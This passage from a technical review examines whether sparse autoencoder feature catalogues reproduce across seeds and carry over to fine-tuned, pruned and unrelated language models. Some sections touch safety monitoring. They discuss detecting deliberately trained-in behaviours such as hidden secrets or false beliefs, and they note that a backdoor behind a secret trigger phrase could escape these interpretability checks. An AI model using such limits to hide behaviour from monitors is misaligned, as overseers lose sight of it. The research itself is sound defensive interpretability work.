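Reproducibility also takes longer to reach than good reconstruction. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found that reconstruction loss for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic stopped improving by pass 20 over the data. The similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73. Random dictionaries would score about 0.30, because the measure matches each latent to the most similar of many candidates. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar delay for short training runs on stored activations. The savings from replaying a small set of activations, which Koriagin and colleagues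 measured by explained variance, may therefore be smaller for a developer who wants reproducible latents.

### The same plane with different axes

An unstable latent may describe something real that another dictionary divides up differently. The earlier example of a model that represents the time of year as a point on a circle shows how. Suppose that two dictionaries each have three latents for the plane containing the circle:

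| | Latents and their directions | A passage about April |
|---|---|---|
| First dictionary | January (1, 0), May (−0.5, 0.87), September (−0.5, −0.87) | 1 × January + 2 × May |
| Second dictionary | March (0.5, 0.87), July (−1, 0), November (0.5, −0.87) | 2 × March + 1 × July |

Both sums come to about (0, 1.7). Every other date also lies on a latent or between two neighbouring ones in each dictionary, so both dictionaries reconstruct the whole year perfectly with at most two active latents. If the dates are spread evenly, training favours neither set. But each direction in one set is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, a cosine similarity of at most 0.5, so no latents would match at a threshold of 0.7.

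Removing all three latents from either dictionary erases the time of year from the activation. Removing a single latent has different effects in the two dictionaries. Removing the January latent from the first moves the April passage to May, but no single removal from the second does this.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this pattern in GPT-2. The unstable latents varied in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions from one dictionary also accounted well for the unstable latents in others. They then built artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was partly consistent across dictionaries.

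The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the example might suggest. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of roughly 500, or about 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with 81% for the stable ones. Knowing that a latent lies in a 500-dimensional space is much less informative than knowing that it lies in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that all unstable latents arise this way.

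Even if two dictionaries shared a plane, a developer could not carry over edits to single latents. Li tried to reproduce the effect of removing one latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second dictionary. This worked for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of poorly matched pairs in each setting. In the example, no fixed mix of the March, July and November latents reproduces the January latent's contribution on every date, because those latents fire at different times of year.

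### Dictionaries for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good scores show that latents reflect what a model has learned, even if the latents depend partly on the seed. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they replaced the weights of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained TopK dictionaries on both the randomized and the original models.

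In many settings, the dictionaries for the random models had explained variance and label scores similar to those for the trained models. Labels for the random version of the smallest model scored noticeably worse than those for the trained version, but for the largest model the scores overlapped. When the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise for each token, the labels scored close to chance, so the test could detect when there was nothing consistent to label.

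A random model can get good scores because some structure is already in the text. Most words are rare, and a random model largely preserves the differences between words. One of its latents might fire whenever the word "stop" appears, and the label "the word stop" would then score well even though the model has learned nothing about stopping.

The control therefore shows that high scores for labels and reconstruction are not evidence of learned computation. It does not show that dictionaries for trained models fail to capture such computation, a conclusion Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. They also found a difference that the usual scores miss. In trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, which is consistent with their representing more abstract concepts, while in random models latents in later layers still fired on only one or a few tokens.

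Reproducibility distinguishes a trained model from a random one much better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many labels still scored well.

In a related control, described in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but made part of the dictionary random. They trained some dictionaries with fixed random directions and others with directions constrained to stay close to their random starting points. These partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for targeted edits to the subject model, compared with 0.72. A dictionary whose directions are largely random can therefore score well even on a test of cause and effect.

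### Does instability make a catalogue arbitrary?

A catalogue can reflect the model rather than chance even if a different seed gives different latents. About half of the latents in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared in nearly every run, and they disappeared when the subject model was random, so they must depend largely on the subject model's training. The others could be different selections from a long list of rare concepts, or different divisions of the same region, as in the calendar example. Neither would make the catalogue arbitrary, although some latents may still be accidents of training.

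Conclusions drawn from latents can also be more stable than the latents themselves. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to small networks that solve equations from physics. SAEs trained with different seeds found directions with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the physical effects were gave consistent results when the networks were retrained. This evidence is indirect because the two results come from retraining different things.

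However, features that recur across training runs are not necessarily correct. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE all reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a close variant called BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, these two types had almost identical stability. Stability therefore seems to be a poor guide to which type finds the true features.

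How much instability matters depends on what the catalogue is for. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. On this view, two different catalogues can both be useful, as two indexes of the same book can, provided that their entries are accurate. A latent that reliably detects legal citations is useful for monitoring them even if no other run would have produced it.

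The other reading treats the catalogue as a complete inventory of everything the model uses. Claiming that a model has no mechanism for deception requires this stronger reading, and seed dependence is direct evidence against it. If a second run on the same model finds interpretable latents that the first run missed, the first catalogue was incomplete, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

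Several runs can help with both uses. If a concept has an even chance of getting a latent in each run, and the runs are independent, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of four runs will find it. For the Llama suite, four runs would cost about $4,000 in computing, compared with $164,000 for scoring one suite's labels. The developer could then score only the latents that reappear, or prioritize unstable ones that look relevant to safety.

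Gerasimov and colleagues also combined latents from several runs into one dictionary, dropped near-duplicates and kept the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, the combined dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable latents. A catalogue built this way would be easier to reproduce but could leave out rare concepts that only one or two runs had found.

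Other researchers want individual training runs to agree more closely. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change to the training method that makes dictionaries trained from different seeds more similar, for both ReLU and TopK. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that TopK dictionaries can be highly consistent with suitable training choices. This suggests that Paulo and Belrose's 30% is not a fixed limit.

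### Comparing the catalogues of two models

Seed dependence makes differences between two models' catalogues hard to interpret. Suppose a latent for flattery appears in the new model's catalogue but not in the old one's. The new model may have learned to represent flattery, or the old dictionary may have missed it. If both models represent flattery and each run independently has an even chance of giving it a latent, this pattern will still occur a quarter of the time.

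A developer therefore needs to know how much two dictionaries for the same model differ. For example, if two runs on the old model share 42% of their latents, and a run on the new model shares 35% with each of them, most of the mismatch would have occurred without any change of model. The right baseline for the 35% is 42%, not 100%. The dictionaries should also match in type, size, sparsity and amount of training, since each affects the overlap.

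A shared seed can also make dictionaries look more alike than they are. Korznikov and colleagues observed that directions often stay near their starting points during training. If two latents start in the same direction and each ends up with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to that start, their similarity to each other will be about $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, even if training moved them in unrelated directions. With different seeds, their similarity would be close to zero.

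This has already affected published comparisons. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same seed, and they suspect this helped another team match latents between layers. *Aligned Training* similarly argues that archetypal SAEs, which tie their latents to examples from the data, appear stable because they share starting values. A developer who starts a new dictionary from an old one to preserve its labels should also expect some agreement that doesn't come from the subject models, and should check that the old labels still predict when the latents fire.

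## Whether a catalogue survives further training of the same model

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the base model, training it further on a smaller set of example conversations to turn it into a chat model. They may then fine-tune it again for a narrow task, or remove some of its weights to make it cheaper to run. A dictionary made for one of these versions often works on the next without being retrained. It is less clear whether the old dictionary also captures the few things that are new in the later version.

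### Why the coordinates persist

Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and uses far less computation than pretraining, so it tends to change the weights only slightly. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which fine-tuned models stayed close to their base models and changed mostly in the upper layers.

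Further training also does not tend to rotate the coordinates. If someone rotated the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would make the same predictions, apart from the effect of some rescaling steps. The loss is therefore the same for every rotation, and its gradient has no component in the direction of a rotation. Two models with different random starting weights still end up with different coordinates, because each keeps the ones that its early training happened to produce.

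Small shifts in the activations reduce explained variance only slightly, because it depends on squared distances. If fine-tuning moves each activation by 20% of its typical distance from the mean, and the old dictionary reconstructs none of that movement, explained variance falls by about $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

### Base dictionaries on chat models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained one dictionary on the middle layer of a base model and another on the same layer of its chat version, then put each into the chat model:

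| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Explained variance | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 69% | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 61% | 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 76% | 0.43 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model | 59% | 0.24 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat model | 79% | 0.06 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base model | Below zero | 6.99 |

On Mistral, the base dictionary disturbed the model's predictions only slightly more than the chat dictionary did, although it explained less of the variance. On Qwen, it disturbed them less than the chat dictionary did. On Gemma, its reconstructions were much worse than returning the mean activation. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the unusually large difference in weights between the base and chat versions of that Gemma model.

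These figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, mostly the start-of-text marker and some newlines. Such tokens made up less than 0.25% of the total in every model, but including them cut the base dictionary's explained variance on Mistral from 61% to 32%. The figures also come from general web text rather than conversations. On about 50 responses from the Mistral chat model, both dictionaries explained less of the variance, with 50% for the base dictionary and 54% for the chat one.

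*DLM-Scope* (2026) reports similar results for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that writes by gradually filling in masked tokens. Dictionaries from the base and instruction-tuned versions had nearly the same effects on the instruction-tuned model at every layer tested except the deepest. This fits earlier evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes the deeper layers, so a developer who reuses a dictionary should check those layers first.

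### Updating the dictionary along with the model

A developer can also continue training the old dictionary on the new model's activations. Kissane and colleagues did this for Mistral with 5 million tokens, rather than the 800 million they had used to train the chat dictionary from scratch. With the very large activations included, the updated dictionary explained 65% of the variance, compared with 69% for the one trained from scratch, and used fewer active latents. This was their first attempt, and they had not searched for good settings.

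According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the company used this approach for every dictionary for a base Gemma 3 model, fine-tuning a version for the corresponding chat model. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from public collections, had the Gemma chat model write the responses, and trained the dictionaries further on the resulting activations. They report that starting from the base dictionary made training converge faster, kept sparsity more stable, and produced pairs of dictionaries that researchers can compare directly.

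An updated dictionary keeps its latents in the same order, so each old label can be carried over to the latent in the same position. There is little evidence that the labels still fit. McDougall and colleagues cite the Mistral experiment to support the claim that latents stay interpretable, but Kissane and colleagues say they did not test whether the updated dictionary was interpretable.

Small shifts can also add up over successive checkpoints. If each update leaves a latent's direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to its previous direction, and the shifts are independent, the similarity to the original after $n$ updates is about $0.98^n$, which is 0.82 after ten updates and below 0.7 after eighteen. Each update would look harmless on its own, so a developer should also compare each new dictionary with the version on which someone last tested the labels.

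Some researchers deliberately keep the dictionary fixed, so that any change in its latents must come from the subject model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies an unchanged Gemma Scope 2 dictionary to four narrow fine-tunes of the Gemma 3 1B chat model to find which latents each one disrupted.

However, a fixed dictionary can describe changes only in terms of its old latents. Gemma 3 1B's activations have 1,152 dimensions. If 262,144 latents pointed in random directions, a new feature with its own random direction would have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.15 to any of them, and most of it would be left in the reconstruction error. A new feature close to old ones would instead change the strengths of latents whose labels describe something else.

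### Pruned models

Pruning makes a model cheaper to run by setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. A method called Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, and removes the weights with the lowest products. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied Google DeepMind's dictionaries to pruned Gemma models without retraining them. For Gemma 3 1B, they found:

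| Weights removed | Unexplained variance | Active latents | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| 30%, Wanda | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| 30%, magnitude | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | Over 1 million |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 64 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens. Borobia and colleagues conclude that developers can keep using an existing dictionary on models pruned by up to 50% with Wanda. But at 50%, Gemma 3 1B could barely predict text, even though the old dictionary still explained 97.6% of the variance in its activations. The two measures can even rank models in opposite order. At 30%, the model pruned by magnitude had lower perplexity than the one pruned with Wanda, but the dictionary reconstructed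 its activations less well.

Transfer was weaker on Gemma 2 2B, where unexplained variance rose from 0.267 to 0.373 with 50% Wanda pruning and to 0.533 with 50% magnitude pruning. A developer could also prune the old dictionary. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes removing at least 25% of the dictionary's weights, with the level chosen so that the pruned dictionary reconstructs activations about as well as one trained on the pruned model.

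Borobia and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on the pruned models and looked for a counterpart to each latent from the original model. After 30% Wanda pruning of Gemma 3 1B, 67% of latents had one. The survival rate was 85% for the rarest fifth and 35% for the most common fifth. This difference may have more to do with how the dictionaries were initialized than with pruning, so it may not be reassuring for a safety team interested in rare concepts.

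Fewer than 4% of latents matched between two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds. The comparisons between original and pruned models used seed 0 as the reference, apparently for both dictionaries. Pruning a model cannot make its latents match better than leaving it unchanged would, so the shared seed probably accounts for much of the 67%. It could also explain why rare latents matched better, since they receive few updates and so stay closest to their starting points.

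### One dictionary for two versions

A crosscoder can compare two versions of a model directly. It reads both models' activations on the same text and gives each latent $j$ a single strength $f_j$, but a separate direction for each model:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

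Here $\tilde{h}$ is a reconstructed activation, $d_j$ is the latent's direction and $b$ is an offset. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its direction for the base model should shrink to zero length. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right).$$

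A value of 1 means the latent contributes only to the chat model, 0 means only to the base model, and 0.5 means the two directions are equally long. Minder and colleagues class latents with values of at least 0.9 as "chat-only".

The original crosscoders encouraged sparsity by penalising $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$. Minder and colleagues found two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look new.

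In complete shrinkage, the penalty wipes out a concept that the base model represents weakly. Suppose a concept contributes an amount $s$ to a model's activation. The crosscoder picks the contribution $u$ that minimises $(s-u)^2 + \lambda u$, which gives

$$u = \max\left(0,\ s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a contribution of 1.0 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8 and a contribution of 0.15 in the base model shrinks to zero, so the latent appears to belong only to the chat model.

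In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents. A shared latent with directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of $f(1+1) = 2f$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together have a combined penalty of $f(1+0) + f(0+1) = 2f$. The loss is the same, so training does not favour the shared latent.

Minder and colleagues corrected this by switching to BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of text. BatchTopK does not penalise the length of a direction, so a weak contribution can be kept. Splitting a concept between two latents uses up two of that fixed number instead of one, so training favours a shared latent.

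To test the correction, they measured how well a supposedly chat-only latent fits each model's activations. For each model, they found the scaling factor $\beta$ that makes the latent's contribution match the activations as closely as possible, then took the ratio

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. Computing the ratio separately for the reconstruction and for the error shows which artifact is responsible. On Gemma 2 2B, the original kind of crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, but most failed this test. Most of the chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed, including latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and different kinds of harmful request.

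The corrected crosscoder still missed much of what chat training had changed. When the researchers added all its latents to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers, this closed 78% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a response, but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part it reconstructed. Researchers also can't use a crosscoder to distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active in new situations.

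### Finding a narrow change

Ordinary crosscoders do worse when fine-tuning changes only one small thing, because the change contributes little to the average reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* addresses this by adding a loss for the difference between the two models' activations. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the models, and only these can reduce the new loss. Part of the training text is responses written by each model, since the effects of fine-tuning are likely to show up there.

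Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues tried the method on ten models with behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained in, such as giving harmful advice or hiding a secret word. A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent that affected the behaviour and fired on relevant text. They compared it with a crosscoder with designated shared features (DSF), which also reserves some latents for what the models have in common, and with BatchTopK at two sparsity levels. The table includes the results for one model trained to believe false baking advice:

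| Method | Successes out of 10 | Explained variance, baking model | Found the baking latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 | 72.65% | Yes |
| DSF | 6 | 72.65% | No |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) | 69.53% | No |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 | 77.73% | No |

DSF explained exactly as much variance as Delta-Crosscoder but missed the belief that had been trained into the model. BatchTopK with 400 active latents explained more variance than either and also missed it. Explained variance therefore did not show whether a method had found the belief.

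The method also passed a test for false alarms. When the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every latent reserved for differences had nearly equal lengths in both, and none affected behaviour. The method doesn't need the fine-tuning data, which is useful when another company did the fine-tuning.

The ten-out-of-ten result comes from small models with one narrow change each, and the researchers knew what to look for. They examined only the three latents with the largest relative difference in each model. Ordinary chat training changes many behaviours at once, so a developer would have to examine a much longer list of latents. A new behaviour may also use a direction that existed before the training. Adding the baking latent to the base model made it accept the false advice too, which suggests that its later layers could already respond to that direction.

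### A behaviour on one token in 100,000

As noted earlier, a dictionary can omit a rare concept and still score well on average. This is the main objection to reusing one, because the few features that further training adds may be those a safety team most wants to find. Suppose a new version of a model has a feature for some harmful behaviour. It fires on one token in 100,000, and the old dictionary misses it entirely. Suppose also that, on those tokens, the missed feature adds an error as large as the average variance of the activations. Explained variance then falls by

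$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 1 = 0.00001,$$

for example from 0.80000 to 0.79999. If the reconstruction raises prediction loss by 5 on those tokens, the average loss rises by 0.00005. The gap between the base and chat dictionaries on Mistral was 400 times larger, and Kissane and colleagues reasonably treated it as small.

Kissane and colleagues evaluated their dictionaries on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so the feature might not appear in the test. If it occurs on average once per 100,000 tokens and occurrences are independent, the chance that 100,000 tokens contain none is about 37%. A 5-million-token update of the dictionary would include about 50 occurrences, and Delta-Crosscoder's 200 million tokens would include about 2,000 if the feature were no more common in its training text.

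A full rebuild on 1.28 billion tokens would include about 12,800 occurrences of the feature, but might still miss it. For a dictionary with 131,072 live latents, one occurrence per 100,000 tokens is only slightly above the threshold found for Claude 3 Sonnet, the frequency at which a concept has about an even chance of getting its own latent. So the objection is partly to judging any dictionary, old or new, by averages.

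A better test would be to look at the tokens where the old dictionary's error grew most. A developer could run both versions of the model on 10 million tokens and rank the tokens by that increase. The new feature would be active on about 100 of them. If all 100 ranked in the top 1,000, they would make up a tenth of that list, and a person or a language model could read the passages in a reasonable time. The developer should list tokens with extremely large activations separately, since they could otherwise fill the top places.

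This test can find only behaviours that occur in the text it uses. If a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, ordinary text may never trigger the feature, in which case neither reusing the dictionary nor rebuilding it would help.

### What each kind of update costs

The table applies the earlier prices to the Llama-3.1 8B suite, which has 131,072 latents in each of 32 layers. Reuse and the short update both include a test on 10 million tokens and a check of the old labels on a random sample of 10,000 latents. The difference-only dictionary has 20,480 latents per layer, and the top three in each layer are labelled and scored.

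| Update | Training tokens | Computing | Labels and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the dictionary unchanged | None | $3 | $390 |
| Update it briefly | 5 million | $7 | $390 |
| Train a difference-only dictionary | 200 million | $70 | $4 |
| Rebuild everything | 1.28 billion | $1,000 | $172,000 |

Most of the saving comes from keeping the labels. The difference-only dictionary also needs some researcher time to test its leading latents and computing to generate responses from both models. It describes only what has changed, so it does not replace the full catalogue. But a developer could combine it with a brief update of the old dictionary for less than $500 in computing and labelling.

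If a developer makes ten versions of a model from one pretraining run, a full catalogue for the first and combined updates for the other nine would cost about $177,000, compared with $1.7 million for ten full catalogues. The estimate assumes that nearly all the old labels still apply. If the developer had to relabel and rescore a tenth of the latents each time, every update would cost about $17,000 more, still far less than a rebuild. The claim that every new model incurs the full cost again is therefore too strong for models from the same pretraining run.

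### Continuations and fresh pretraining runs

None of these savings apply if the developer starts again from random weights. A release is a continuation if its training started from the old model's weights, as in chat tuning, reinforcement learning, pruning or further pretraining on new text. It is a fresh run if training started from new random weights, even with the same architecture and training data. A smaller model trained from random weights to imitate a larger one is also a fresh run.

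Version names are a poor guide to whether one model was trained from another. The chat version of Gemma 3 1B was made by further training the base version, but Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 27B come from separate training runs.

A developer knows whether one of its models was trained from another. Someone who has only the weights can compare corresponding weight matrices if they have the same shapes. Their cosine similarity will usually be high if one model continues the other's training and close to zero if the two were trained separately. The failure on Gemma v1 2B shows that even a chat model released as a version of a base model can differ too much from it for the dictionary to transfer, so the dictionary is worth testing too.

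Crosscoders can compare models from separate runs, but they have to learn how the two models' coordinates relate from matched text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes using 100 million activation pairs to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B.

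## Whether one catalogue can serve unrelated models

Separately trained models have different activation coordinates, so a developer cannot copy a dictionary from one to another. The developer may be able to learn a map between the models' activations and keep the old labels, which researchers have done with some success for small models. It is much less clear whether a catalogue carried over this way can describe features that only the new model has.

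### Translating between coordinates

An invented example shows why copying fails. Suppose two models have only two numbers per activation and both represent French text and legal language:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for French text | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Direction for legal language | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| A French contract: 2 × French + 1 × legal | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |

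The second model's directions are the first model's, rotated by about 53 degrees. If a developer used the first model's dictionary to read the second model's activation, it would give a strength of 0.4 for French and 2.2 for legal language, so the contract would hardly look French at all. Rotating the activation back gives the right strengths:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 2.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

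The developer does not know the angle in advance, but can run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix that converts one model's activations into the other's. In this example, two texts are enough. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the fit needs at least 4,096 texts. With only 1,000, some matrix would almost always fit perfectly, even if the two models had nothing in common. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly argues that on a small sample, a flexible enough map makes the claim that two models resemble each other nearly trivial. A fair test therefore uses texts that were left out of the fit.

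Real models can differ by more than a rotation. A matrix can also map between activations of different lengths and undo stretching along some directions, but it cannot add a feature that the second model lacks.

### Do models converge on the same representations?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that models represent things more similarly as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. If this is true, maps between models should become easier to find. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards.

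Two models have different coordinates, so researchers usually compare the similarities among a set of texts in one model with those in the other. One measure counts how many of each text's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' full tables of similarities between texts and gives 1 if the tables match.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues question the evidence for convergence. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for shuffled data, most of the growth in CKA with model size disappeared, but the growth in neighbour overlap remained. This means that as models get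 larger, they place more of the same texts near each other, but the distances between texts become little more alike.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA, because it works on the highest score across many pairs of layers. They consider it an open question whether the whole space converges.

Some of the similarity is also unrelated to training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between models with random weights. They conclude that much of the resemblance comes from the shared transformer architecture.

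Neither side's evidence settles whether a catalogue can be reused. A linear map can stretch some directions more than others, so it may connect two models even when distances between representations differ from one model to the other. But two models can be similar on average while each has rare concepts that the other lacks. Researchers have to compare the models' feature dictionaries to find out whether labels carry over.

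### Matching two finished dictionaries

Early comparisons started with a separate dictionary for each model. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran two models on the same text and paired each latent with the one in the other dictionary whose activation strengths correlated best with its own. They compared these strengths token by token, so both models had to split text into tokens the same way.

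They then discarded doubtful pairs, such as those that fired mainly on punctuation or shared no keyword among their five strongest tokens. For the rest, they checked whether the latents had a similar arrangement in both dictionaries, for example whether latents far apart in one were also far apart in the other. A rotation does not affect these distances. The arrangements were highly similar in the middle layers of several pairs of Pythia, Gemma and Llama models. But the filtering left only latents with a plausible partner, so this result does not show how much of a catalogue could carry over.

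Later measurements suggest that much of a catalogue cannot serve unrelated models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) matched dictionaries for four models from different developers and found a median correlation of only 0.45 between the strengths of matched latents. Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds reached 0.77, so matching is imperfect even within one model. Matching also saves no training, because the developer must first train a dictionary for the new model.

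### Training one dictionary for several models

Ognev and colleagues avoided this problem by training one SAE on all four models at once, using the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The dictionary had 32,768 latents, with 128 active per token, and covered one layer about 85% of the way through each model.

The researchers first had to find matching activations, because the four models split text differently. One might treat "1989" as a single token while another uses "198" and "9". Their software extends the window of tokens in each model until all four windows contain the same text, then takes the activation at the last token of each. In 93% of cases, a single token was enough in every model. Nearly all the failures involved scripts such as Khmer or very long strings of digits.

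Each model $m$ has its own encoder and decoder, which connect its activation $x_m$ to the shared list of latents:

$$a_m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^m(x_m - b_m) + b_{\text{lat}}^m\big), \qquad \hat{x}_m = W_{\text{dec}}^m\,z_m + b_m.$$

Here $a_m$ holds the strengths of all the latents, and $z_m$ keeps only the selected ones. The models share the numbering of the latents, but each latent has a different direction in each model. Training pushes latent 500, for example, to represent the same concept in all of them, so they also share its label.

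To select the latents for a piece of text, the method adds up the strengths from all four models and keeps the largest totals. It first divides each model's strengths by their overall length:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right).$$

Without this division, the model with the largest activations would dominate. An invented case with two models and one active latent shows the difference:

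| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths in the first model (length 5) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Strengths in the second model (length 1,000) | 0 | 600 | 800 |
| Plain total | 3 | 604 | 800 |
| Total after dividing by length | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The plain total selects latent 3, which the first model does not use. The normalised total selects latent 2, which is strong in both models. These four models have this problem because their typical activation sizes differ by a factor of up to about a thousand. In a test without normalisation, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total.

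Without a further constraint, latent 500 could mean different things in different models. The method therefore adds a penalty for errors made when one model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from another model's latent strengths, after adjusting for scale. In small test runs, one model's strengths explained 60% of the variance in another's activations with this penalty and 4% without it.

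A monitor normally runs on one model at a time, so the dictionary must also work when the other three are absent. Half of the time during training, the method uses only one model, chosen at random, to determine the latents, which is a form of dropout. Without this dropout, explained variance for Gemma running alone fell from 0.727 to 0.155 in the test runs.

With each model running alone, the finished dictionary came close to the four dedicated ones:

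| Subject model | Dedicated dictionary | Shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.838 | 0.804 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.807 | 0.794 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.812 | 0.795 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.868 | 0.821 |
| Average explained variance | 0.831 | 0.803 |

The shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the average explained variance. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same four models had an average explained variance of only 0.574. The shared latents also behaved more consistently across models than matched latents did, with a median correlation of 0.785 when each model ran alone. About 31 of the 50 passages that most strongly activated a typical shared latent in one model were also in its top 50 in another, compared with about 13 for matched latents.

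The models still differed in which latents they used. Of the 128 latents active on a token, all four models shared about 59. Reconstructions from these shared latents alone explained an average of 72.5% of the variance.

### Adding a new model to a frozen dictionary

Developers need to add newly released models to a finished dictionary without disturbing its labels. Ognev and colleagues did this by freezing everything they had already trained and giving the new model its own encoder and decoder. During training, the old models' activations determine the latents half of the time, and the new model's activations do so the rest of the time. Using the old models' activations teaches the new encoder to follow the latents' existing meanings.

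The table compares the result with a dictionary trained only for the added model:

| Added model | Relation to the original four | Explained variance relative to its own dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Each original model in turn, added to the other three | Held out from the first training | 0.979 on average |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Different design, with a simpler form of attention in three of every four blocks | 0.972 |
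| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Chat version of one of the four | 1.006 |
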